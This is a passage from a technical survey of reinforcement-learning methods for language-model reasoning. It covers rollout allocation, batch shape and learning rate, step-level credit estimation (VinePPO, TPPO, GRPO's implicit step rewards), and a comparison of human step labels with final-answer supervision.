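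Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on DAPO-Math-17k, with an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They added VIP to both RLOO and Dr. GRPO. In 24 comparisons, average accuracy was higher with VIP in 19, lower in three and the same in two. The largest improvement was for RLOO on the 7-billion-parameter model with 16 rollouts, where accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 8 rollouts, RLOO's accuracy on the same exam rose from 3.4% to 9.7%.

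These gains may be smaller than they appear. As the paper defines them, RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor in the advantage, 8/7 for groups of eight. But on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 8 rollouts and without VIP, Dr. GRPO scored 7.9% on the 2024 exam, more than twice RLOO's score. Such a large difference suggests that the runs were very noisy or that the learning rate suited one algorithm and not the other. In the same setting, the paper also tried the opposite of VIP's rule, giving more rollouts to problems with *less* variable answers. This scored 4.9%, still better than an equal split. The RLOO baseline in that setting was probably an unlucky or badly tuned run, which would explain part of VIP's improvement there.

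VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026), also favours half-solved problems. It gives each problem in a batch a few rollouts, keeps the problems with the highest reward variance, gives those more rollouts, and repeats until the budget runs out. VIP gives half-solved problems more rollouts because their gradients are noisy, whereas VIGOR does so because it uses reward variance as a sign of a strong gradient. Both reasons can be right, since $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the signal and the noise in the K-chain model. However, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the size of GRPO's gradient cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, so a problem with high reward variance may still have a small gradient.

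VIGOR reached its target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final result on a programming benchmark with 1.49 times fewer. It needs no predictor, but it can miss hard problems. If it started with four rollouts, the rewards for a problem with $p = 0.05$ would vary only 19% of the time.

### Many problems or many rollouts

A training run can also use its budget to cover more problems, with fewer rollouts on each. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, analyse this choice for a batch of $B$ rollouts with $m$ on each problem. If the baselines are fixed in advance, the variance of the batch gradient is

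$$\frac{\Sigma_w}{B} + \frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}.$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ is the average variance among rollouts on the same problem, and $\Sigma_b$ is the variance of the true gradient from one problem to another. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts. The second grows with $m$, because a larger $m$ means fewer problems and a less representative batch. The best choice is therefore one rollout on each of $B$ problems.

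Choi and colleagues checked this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, comparing one rollout on each of $B$ problems with eight rollouts on each of $B/8$ problems. Both arrangements took their baselines from eight separate rollouts generated beforehand, so only the number of problems differed. Variance was higher with eight rollouts per problem at every checkpoint, and the gap was wider when the data mixed several subjects than when it contained only mathematics.

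The size of the effect depends on how different the problems are. The ratios reported earlier, which Gong and colleagues measured, correspond to $\Sigma_w/\Sigma_b$. For base conversion, the ratio is 7.5, and going from one rollout per problem to eight raises the variance by 82%. For GSM8K, the ratio is 316, and the same change raises the variance by only 2%. When the rollouts on a single problem are this noisy, spreading them over more problems helps very little.

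The experiment also didn't count the sampling needed to compute the baselines. A method that samples once per problem has no group to compute a baseline from. Gong and colleagues include this sampling in their calculation and find that the best group size for GSM8K is about 18. Choi and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by predicting the baseline. Their algorithm samples two rollouts per problem and fits a simple linear model to the language model's internal activations. It uses the activations from one rollout to predict the baseline for the other, so the baseline stays independent of the rollout it applies to. If the prediction is accurate, small groups become practical.

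### Batch shape and learning rate

Comparisons between selection methods can change with settings that most papers hold fixed. Koyluoglu compared random problem selection with his own method in ten batch shapes, with at least three learning rates for each method in each shape and two seeds per setting.

His method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it keeps a probability distribution over how much rewards currently vary within groups. It then draws a random value from each bin's distribution and picks a problem from the bin with the highest draw. This favors bins with high estimated variation while still returning to bins it has not tried for a while.

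With each method at its best learning rate, TSC scored higher in seven of the ten shapes, by 0.64 points on average. Random selection was ahead by 0.33 points with 4 problems and 16 rollouts each, while TSC was ahead by 2.07 points with 32 problems and 4 rollouts each. Random selection needs large groups to get a gradient, but TSC does not, because it already picks problems with mixed results.

The learning rate mattered as much. In the shapes where both methods ran at a rate of $10^{-5}$, TSC led by an average of 0.26 points at that rate and 1.31 points at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. In the smallest batch, random selection scored 40.95% at the lower rate and 36.89% at the higher one, so a comparison at the wrong rate could show a spurious improvement of about four points.

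The next table compares several methods at a budget of 64 training rollouts per step. Offline filtering removes the problems that the untrained model solved in none or all of its eight attempts.

| Method | Problems × rollouts | Rollouts generated per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 8 × 8 | 64 | 40.2% |
| Offline filtering | 8 × 8 | 64 | 41.2% |
| Random selection | 4 × 16 | 64 | 41.6% |
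| TSC | 8 × 8 | 64 | 42.3% |
| DAPO | 8 × 8 | 137 | 42.5% |

Changing the batch from 8 × 8 to 4 × 16 improved random selection by 1.4 points, more than offline filtering did, and required no information about the problems. If only the 8 × 8 shape were tested, TSC would appear to gain 2.0 points over random selection. Its gain over the best random setting with the same budget is 0.6 points.

Some of this variation is chance. Koyluoglu reports that the average gain of 0.64 points is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.8 points for a single shape. Random selection's lead of 0.33 points is less than half of that, so the evidence that TSC's advantage shrinks in some shapes is stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

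### Lower variance and faster learning

The usual analysis of gradient descent shows why the learning rate is so closely tied to the noise. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $V$ the variance of its estimate, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L$ a bound on the curvature of the objective. The expected improvement from one step is at least

$$\eta\,\|g\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\|g\|^2 + V\right).$$

Yao and colleagues' convergence theorem for GVM has the same structure, with a benefit proportional to $\eta$ and a noise penalty proportional to $\eta^2$. If the learning rate is very small, the penalty is negligible and reducing the variance achieves almost nothing. The benefit comes from being able to take larger steps. At the best learning rate, the guaranteed improvement is

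$$\frac{\|g\|^4}{2L\left(\|g\|^2 + V\right)}.$$

When the noise dominates, halving $V$ roughly doubles this if the learning rate also doubles. Keeping the old learning rate in an experiment forfeits most of the gain.

Lower variance helps only if the true gradient $g$ stays the same. Allocation rules such as VIP leave $g$ unchanged when they average each problem's rollouts separately, because they change the precision of each problem's estimate but not its weight. Rules that select problems change $g$. Minimising the variance would then be a bad goal, because it would favour problems that the model always or never solves, which have the least gradient variance.

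In the K-chain model, which problems are worth the rollouts depends on the objective. For the success probability, both $\|g\|^2$ and $V$ are proportional to $p(1-p)$, so in the noisy regime the improvement is too. The improvement is about five times as large for a problem with $p = 0.5$ as for one with $p = 0.05$, even though the gradient of the first is noisier. For the log-probability, the improvement is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, so it is 19 times as large for the harder problem.

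Koyluoglu's results are also evidence against using wasted groups to measure lost learning. TSC removed between 55% and 96% of the all-agree groups, depending on the batch shape, but this share did not correlate with the gain in accuracy (the 95% interval runs from −0.63 to +0.63). TSC removed the largest share in the 4 × 32 shape, where accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and only 57% in the 32 × 4 shape, where accuracy rose by 2.1. The gain was larger when each step covered a wider range of difficulty (a correlation of 0.88). The wider range may not be the cause either, since deliberately widening it within a fixed batch shape improved accuracy much less than the correlation predicted.

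Even a clear gradient may improve skills that the final test does not need. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that penalizes problems with repeated all-agree groups and samples a problem more often if its gradient points in a direction that improves accuracy on a small set of target problems.

TSC, which favours half-solved problems, made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve at all. Averaged over Koyluoglu's ten batch shapes, the model solved 15.1% of test problems in all 16 attempts with TSC and 14.2% with random selection. It solved 75.0% at least once with TSC and 75.5% with random selection, a difference within the noise.

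## Estimating each step's credit from final answers alone

Group baselines and better allocation of rollouts still give every token in a rollout the same weight, whether or not it affected the outcome. Step values allow the weight to vary from step to step, and estimating them requires no labels beyond the answer check.

### Credit as a change in success probability

A step's credit is its advantage, which is the step value after it minus the step value before it. Suppose a four-step chain has a success probability of 0.25 at the start and after the first step, 0.75 after the second and third steps, and 1 after the fourth. The steps' credits are then 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.25. The first step might restate the problem, the second choose the right method, the third do routine algebra, and the fourth finish a calculation that the model gets wrong a quarter of the time.

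Write $V_0$ for the starting success probability, $V_t$ for the value after step $t$, and $V_T = R$ for the outcome. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = R - V_0.$$

Here the sum is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and uniform credit gives this total to every token in the chain. If the fourth calculation is wrong instead, the credits are 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.75, which sum to −0.25. Uniform credit then makes all four steps less likely, including the second, which tripled the chance of success.

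A third choice of weight is the reward minus the value just before the step. The table gives all three weights, first for the correct chain and then for the wrong one.

| Weight on the step's tokens | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $R - V_0$ | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| Reward minus value before the step, $R - V_{t-1}$ | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.25 / −0.75 |
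| Step's own credit, $V_t - V_{t-1}$ | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / −0.75 |

All three have the same expected gradient. The credits of earlier steps are already fixed when the model writes step $t$, so they act as a baseline. The credits of later steps average to zero given the text so far. Removing either group therefore changes only the variance of the gradient estimate.

Using exact step credits instead of uniform credit can greatly reduce the noise. The mean squared credits of all the steps add up to $p(1-p)$, as shown earlier, while uniform credit gives each step a mean squared weight of $p(1-p)$. With ten steps whose scores are about equally large, exact step credits would therefore cut the variance to roughly a tenth. In the earlier example of $T$ two-way choices, where only the first affects the answer, they would remove the noise completely, because every stylistic choice would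 get zero weight.

Nobody has the exact values, however, and every way of estimating them brings in some noise or bias of its own.

### Learned value networks

PPO's value network learns from final rewards alone. Its target for every prefix of a rollout is that rollout's final reward, which is either 0 or 1. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean target given the prefix, which here is the probability of success from that prefix. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions would equal the step values.

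PPO turns these predictions $\hat V_t$ into weights by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the estimated credits of the current step and all later ones, shrinking each by a further factor of $\lambda$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,(\hat V_{t+l} - \hat V_{t+l-1}),$$

with the last value replaced by the actual reward. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the step's own estimated credit. At $\lambda = 1$ it telescopes to $R - \hat V_{t-1}$.

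$\lambda$ determines how much an inaccurate network can harm the gradient estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the prediction is only a baseline that depends on earlier text, so even a badly wrong network leaves the expected gradient correct but fails to reduce the variance. At $\lambda = 0$, the network's errors bias the gradient directly. The method needs no extra rollouts, but the network takes about 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimizer's data, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025).

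### Fresh rollouts from every step

VinePPO estimates the values by sampling instead of using a network. At each step boundary in a training rollout, the current model generates $K$ continuations of the text so far, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. Every token in a step is weighted by the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. (The survey by Zhang gives the weight as $R - V$ for each token, but the VinePPO paper defines it as the difference between successive values.) The algorithm does not train on the extra continuations.

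The estimates are unbiased for any $K$ but noisy. A value $V$ estimated from $K$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, which is about 0.17 for $V = 0.5$ and VinePPO's default of nine rollouts. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24. With that much noise, the decisive second step in the example, which has a credit of 0.5, would usually stand out, but a step with a credit of 0.05 would not. Reducing the standard error of that smaller credit to 0.025 would take 800 rollouts at each end of the step.

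Neighbouring credits also share an estimate: the value estimated between two steps is added to the first step's credit and subtracted from the second's. If that estimate is too low by chance, the first step seems harmful and the second helpful. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example in which two routine lines of algebra, adding fractions with a common denominator, have credits of −0.3 and +0.4. They remark that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. A single estimate that was too low by chance could explain both credits.

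The noise is much smaller when the model's chance of success is near 0 or 1. If the model is certain to succeed or certain to fail, all nine rollouts agree and the estimate is exact. For a step that changes nothing on a problem the model solves half the time, the mean squared weight is 0.25 under uniform credit and $0.5/K$ under VinePPO with $K$ rollouts per step. VinePPO's figure is therefore 0.056 with nine rollouts, the same as uniform credit with two, and twice as large with one. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even one rollout per step worked fairly well, presumably because so many steps have values near 0 or 1.

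The number of tokens generated for these estimates grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. A 500-token solution in ten steps needs 90 continuations, or about 25,000 tokens. A solution 46 times as long (23,000 tokens), divided into steps of the same size, needs about 4,100 continuations, or around 48 million tokens, which is about 1,900 times as many. Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

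### VinePPO against PPO and uniform credit

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K and on MATH, after fine-tuning each model on that data set's written solutions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, RLOO, repeated rejection sampling and a form of preference training. Every method got 64 training rollouts per problem over the whole run, not counting VinePPO's additional continuations.

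VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both data sets with both models, and its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 42.8%. It was slower per step and faster overall:

| Model, trained on MATH | Seconds per step, PPO / VinePPO | Steps needed to match PPO's best | Time needed to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 / 380 | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
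| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 / 583 | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, a ninth as many steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, should make training 1.9 times faster, but the reported speed-up is 3.0. Either the step times changed substantially during training or one of the numbers is wrong. These speed-ups are relative to PPO. GRPO and RLOO need neither a value network nor continuations, and the experiment does not show how well they would perform with the same computing time spent on larger groups.

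On RhoMath, accuracy rose as the number of continuations $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9, and the runs with larger $K$ also learned faster in wall-clock time.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step and treated the success rate as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of this value. On MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of PPO's value network slowly rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time throughout. With nine rollouts, VinePPO's estimates can only be multiples of one ninth. The closest multiples to 0.5 are both 0.056 away, so an estimate of a true value of 0.5 could never count as correct. Most of the steps must therefore have had values near 0 or 1 already, so VinePPO's accuracy reflects the chains as much as the method.

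In a second test, the value network had to choose among five possible next steps from the same point. For most of the training run, it picked the one with the highest true value about as often as chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a chain, where the text is more varied, while VinePPO's shrank. Yet the network scored well on the standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in values. A network could score well on that measure by predicting only how hard each problem is, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

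According to their formulas, Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO and VinePPO runs differ both in how they estimate values and in how they weight each step. PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$, which makes a step's weight $R - \hat V_{t-1}$, whereas VinePPO uses the step's own credit. Some of VinePPO's gain may therefore come from its more local weight, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only value estimation differs and that the comparison isolates the effect of better credit. Putting nine-rollout values into PPO's formula would separate the two effects.

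### How success probability moves along a chain

In VinePPO's measurements on MATH, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one eight-step solution for the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square had credits of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six had none.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the same quantity more precisely, with 128 continuations per point. They sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, then kept the correct responses to problems that the model did not always solve. The table shows how many of these chains had a success probability that never fell much, fell sharply, rose sharply, or stayed near zero until a jump at the very end.

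| Model | Never falls | Sharp fall | Sharp rise | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Most successful chains include at least one stretch that made success less likely. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have more erratic curves, but the table supports this only weakly. The two Llama models are about as erratic as the small reasoning model and more erratic than the large one.

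They also prove that, among chains that end correctly, the average success probability never falls from one token to the next. The reason is short. Among successful chains, a continuation with value $V'$ is over-represented in proportion to $V'$, so if the current value is $V$, the average next value is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V'^2]}{V} = V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V')}{V} \ge V.$$

This is consistent with the table, because an average can rise steadily while individual chains go down blind alleys and recover.

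The probability of success sometimes rises at surprising steps. On one problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability rose only slightly while it did most of the difficult mathematics, and rose more at an easy-looking piece of arithmetic at the end. Credit in this sense measures what is hard for the particular model, so a long multiplication that the model always gets right has a credit of zero, even though the solution would fail without it.

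The pattern also holds at a coarser scale. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 continuations at each of nine evenly spaced points in responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. Between neighbouring points, a tenth of the response apart, the measured success rate did not change in 28% to 53% of cases, depending on the training run and checkpoint. It changed by more than one standard error in only 32% to 48%. Estimating every step equally well therefore uses most of the continuations on text where the success rate shows no clear change.

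### Trees and segments

Estimating fewer values saves computation. SPO (Segment Policy Optimization), as Zhang describes it, cuts the chain where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another and estimates one credit per segment. TEMPO branches at decision points and passes the outcomes back up the resulting tree.

Sampling rollouts as a tree requires generating less text because the rollouts share their beginnings. Suppose a solution has four segments of equal length and the model branches in two after each of the first three. This gives eight complete solutions from 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 segments, compared with 32 for eight separate rollouts. The value after any segment is the average reward of the solutions that pass through it. Unlike VinePPO's continuations, all eight solutions can also serve as training data.

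The estimates get worse in deeper layers. Eight solutions pass through the first segment but only two through each segment in the third layer, where the standard error at $V = 0.5$ is 0.35. The eight outcomes are also not independent, since solutions that share a beginning tend to succeed or fail together.

A version of the group-mean problem also occurs in trees. If a branch point has two branches and the algorithm subtracts the average of both, each branch's own result is part of its baseline, so the expected credit is half the true credit. Subtracting only the other branch's average corrects this, much as RLOO does for whole rollouts. TEMPO also replaces some outcomes with estimated values from lower branches, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

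### Step rewards inside GRPO

Rollouts on the same problem often begin with the same words, so ordinary groups contain small trees by accident. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) shows that GRPO already gives such shared text its own step reward.

Suppose two of four attempts open with the same sentence and then diverge, while the other two open differently. One attempt in each pair is right, so the group's mean reward is 0.5, and the two attempts that share an opening have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 before normalisation. The shared sentence has the same score in both attempts, so its two updates cancel exactly. Its net weight is zero, which is the average reward of the attempts that share it (0.5) minus the group mean (0.5).

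The general proof uses the same calculation. If $m$ rollouts share all the text up to and including a token, their updates on that token add up to $m$ times the token's score times the rollouts' average advantage. GRPO's loss therefore equals the loss of a method that gives each shared stretch of text its own reward, equal to the average outcome of the rollouts that contain it. The theorem assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group, as in DAPO.

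This is an identity, so it adds no information to GRPO. The implicit weight also differs from step credit as defined above, because GRPO subtracts the group mean for every stretch rather than the value just before that stretch. Even with perfect estimates, the four-step chain would have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the routine third step would get credit for the second step's contribution.

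How much this matters depends on how much text the rollouts share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of 6 and of 36. At least two rollouts had a common beginning in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups of 6 and in every group of 36, though a single shared opening word was enough to count. The proportion of shared text grew as training went on and the model's answers became less varied. Rollouts that diverge early but later carry out the same calculation count as sharing nothing after the first different word.

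Sullivan and Koller regard the factor $m$ as a flaw. If three rollouts share an opening with a below-average success rate, GRPO lowers that opening's probability three times over, even when one of the three is the best rollout in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share it. In four comparisons on five mathematics benchmarks, switching from GRPO to λ-GRPO changed average accuracy from 48.4% to 55.8% and from 53.9% to 57.4% on the reasoning model, and from 8.4% to 10.0% and from 10.0% to 9.7% on a small Llama model. These averages are rough because two of the benchmarks are small: AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40.

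The theoretical case for removing the factor $m$ is less clear than the results. The factor makes the sample represent the model's own distribution, in which some openings are more common than others. Without it, the update no longer estimates the gradient of the success probability. Removing it does protect rare good solutions that begin like bad ones, which may help exploration. In a toy task, the best path began like several heavily penalised ones, and a mediocre reward was easy to find elsewhere. At the end of training in one setting of this task, the model took the best path about 75% of the time with λ-GRPO and never with GRPO.

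### Better value networks

Sampling continuations takes too much compute for long chains, so a value network that could distinguish good steps from bad would be useful. Wang and colleagues first tested how well PPO's value network does this by comparing the direction of its predicted changes in value with the direction measured from continuations. The two agreed 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, the model went from a correct statement that $\sin^2 x = 0$ to the false claim that $x = 0$ is the only solution. The measured success probability fell by 0.99, but the network predicted a rise of 0.04.

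TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) builds the network's output from changes. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} - \log\frac{V_{t-1}}{1-V_{t-1}} = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{token} \mid \text{success})}{\Pr(\text{token} \mid \text{failure})},$$

where both probabilities are also conditional on the text so far. In the four-step chain, the second step changes the odds of success from 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, which multiplies them by nine. This means that the model writes that step nine times as often in attempts that go on to succeed as in attempts that go on to fail.

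TPPO's network outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as PPO, with a cross-entropy loss, and needs no additional rollouts. SPPO, a recent method, replaces token-level values with one predicted success rate for the whole response. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight rollouts per problem.

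| Model | PPO | GRPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 45.9 |

PPO, GRPO and SPPO score within about a point of one another, as expected if PPO's token-level values contain almost no information about individual steps. TPPO scores well above all three. With one rollout per problem, which leaves GRPO no group to compare, TPPO beat PPO by 7.5 points on the 8-billion-parameter model.

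Whether better step credit caused these gains is less certain. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same fixed model with the same loss, TPPO's network predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard one. During full training the lead grew to between 4 and 7 percentage points, but TPPO's network still got the direction wrong nearly half the time.

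Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with the measured sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. Most of that difference probably comes simply from the range of TPPO's predictions. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so the advantage is $R - \hat V$. If $\hat V$ is between 0 and 1, this is always positive after a correct answer and negative after a wrong one, as it should be. TPPO's predictions must lie in that range, unlike the standard network's. In a separate test, a standard network with bounded outputs and the cross-entropy loss did better than PPO but worse than TPPO. More stable training may explain part of the remaining gap. On one programming benchmark, PPO lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%.

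### Comparing a step with an alternative

Step credit compares a step with the model's average behaviour, whereas counterfactual methods compare it with a particular alternative. They replace the step, let the model continue from both versions, and subtract one success rate from the other. Zhang's survey describes several variants. In InT, the model proposes changes to its own steps and checks whether they alter the outcome. SPRO deletes a step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. C3 and CCPO apply similar comparisons to the actions of AI agents.

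A step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the mask problem, "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" has a credit of 0.4 relative to the model's average, but 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 relative to "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day". Deleting the step gives a different quantity, since removing a routine but necessary multiplication could ruin a solution even though writing it received no credit.

If the alternative is fixed in advance, its value is an ordinary baseline and the expected training gradient stays correct. If the alternative depends on what the model wrote, for example its second choice at that point, the gradient can be biased. With only two options, this bias just doubles the size of the expected update, but with more options it can change the update's direction. For each step examined, these methods use about as much computation as VinePPO and have about the same sampling error, so they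 save computation only if they examine few steps.

### Problems the model never solves

If no continuation from any point succeeds, every estimated value is zero and so is every credit. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this with a search puzzle. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero after training with Dr. GRPO, VinePPO and two other methods designed for hard problems, even though VinePPO ran for about five times as long as Dr. GRPO. On a version with three branches of three nodes, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all four methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO.

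Giving steps nonzero credit is not enough for a model to learn. One of the other methods measures a step's credit by how much the step helps a second, stronger model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with second models that could already solve 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, and about half or more of the steps then had nonzero credit. The model in training still learned nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the second model was too different from the one in training.

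Plain outcome rewards did work when the training mix included an equal number of easier puzzles with five branches of five nodes. Other easier puzzles taught the model habits that didn't help with the hard version. It learned to check only two branches when the easier puzzles had two long branches, and to look up the answer in the list when they had five shorter branches. These experiments used one small model and one kind of puzzle, but VinePPO's failure follows from its formula and would occur with any model.

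If the model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.001$, eight rollouts have a 0.8% chance of containing a success. Adding 90 continuations to each rollout raises the chance of at least one success to as much as 52%. But a single success among the nine continuations from one point gives the step before that point a credit of 0.11 and usually gives the next step −0.11, and these credits are mostly noise.

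### Restarting from text

Methods that continue from the middle of a chain usually feed the text so far back into the model as a new prompt. This restores the state the model was in when it wrote that text, except for small rounding differences. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how the software batches requests. The rounding differences slightly change the next-token probabilities, which can lead the model to write a different continuation.

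In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K problems. He picked tokens where the model's top two choices were close, estimated the credit of the chosen token relative to the alternative from four continuations of each, and repeated this with the same random seeds. When both runs resumed from the model's saved internal state, the estimates differed in sign (positive, negative or zero) at 15% of the tokens where at least one run gave a nonzero estimate. When the second run restarted from text, they differed at 34%. Most of these were changes between zero and a nonzero value, and reversals between positive and negative made up only 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for the saved state. All the differences disappeared with software that fixes the order of the additions.

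For training, this is probably a minor problem. The errors averaged about zero (−0.011, 95% interval −0.029 to +0.006), so they should not bias a gradient that averages over many steps. The runs also shared their random seeds, which training runs do not. With fresh seeds, estimates from four continuations would often disagree even if the restart were perfect, because their standard error is about 0.35 when both success rates are near 0.5.

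The effect matters more when researchers use such estimates to pick "critical" tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two selections made from the saved state shared 84% of their combined tokens, while a selection made by restarting from text shared 68% with one made from the saved state.

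## Human step labels compared with final-answer labels

All the step credits described so far are derived from final answers, which requires many extra rollouts or a value network that is often wrong. People can instead read a chain and mark the step where it fails. Two experiments shaped the debate over whether such labels are worth paying for. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that supervising steps and supervising final answers gave similar accuracy on grade-school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024, first released by OpenAI in May 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on harder competition problems.

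### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter language model and used 7,118 GSM8K problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They gave the "few-shot" models five worked examples in the prompt and no other human-written chains. They trained the other models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the human-written solution to every training problem.

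Some models then went through expert iteration, the cycle of sampling, selecting and imitating described earlier, with one of three selection rules:

- Final-answer training kept solutions with the correct answer.
- ORM training drew 96 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest ORM score.
- PRM training built a solution one step at a time, drawing 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest PRM score.

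On the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the final one.

Raters labeled solutions for the PRM by comparing them with a reference solution and looking for the first major mistake, a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the answer. Only 21 of 91 candidate raters passed the qualifying test. After cleaning, the data set had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The ORM's labels required no raters, so the ORM could be trained on 96 solutions to every training problem, or about 683,000 in all. Because there were so few step labels, the PRM's training started from the trained ORM's parameters. Comparing the two models therefore shows only what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

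A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so the experiment also measured *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. In one such solution, a boat takes on 0.2 litres of water per foot and travels 80 feet. A misplaced decimal point in the reasoning gives a total of 1.6 litres, but the model's final answer is 16, which is correct. Two raters read 200 correct-answer solutions from each model.

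The table gives the results in percent. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, estimates the share of test problems with both a correct answer and a sound reasoning chain.

| Training | Final choice | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) | Correct and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer | vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 61 |
| SFT | vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 69 |
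| SFT + final-answer | vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 70 |
| Few-shot + final-answer | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 73 |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 81 |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 83 |
| SFT + final-answer | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 83 |
| Few-shot + ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 81 |
| SFT + ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 84 |
| SFT + PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 84 |

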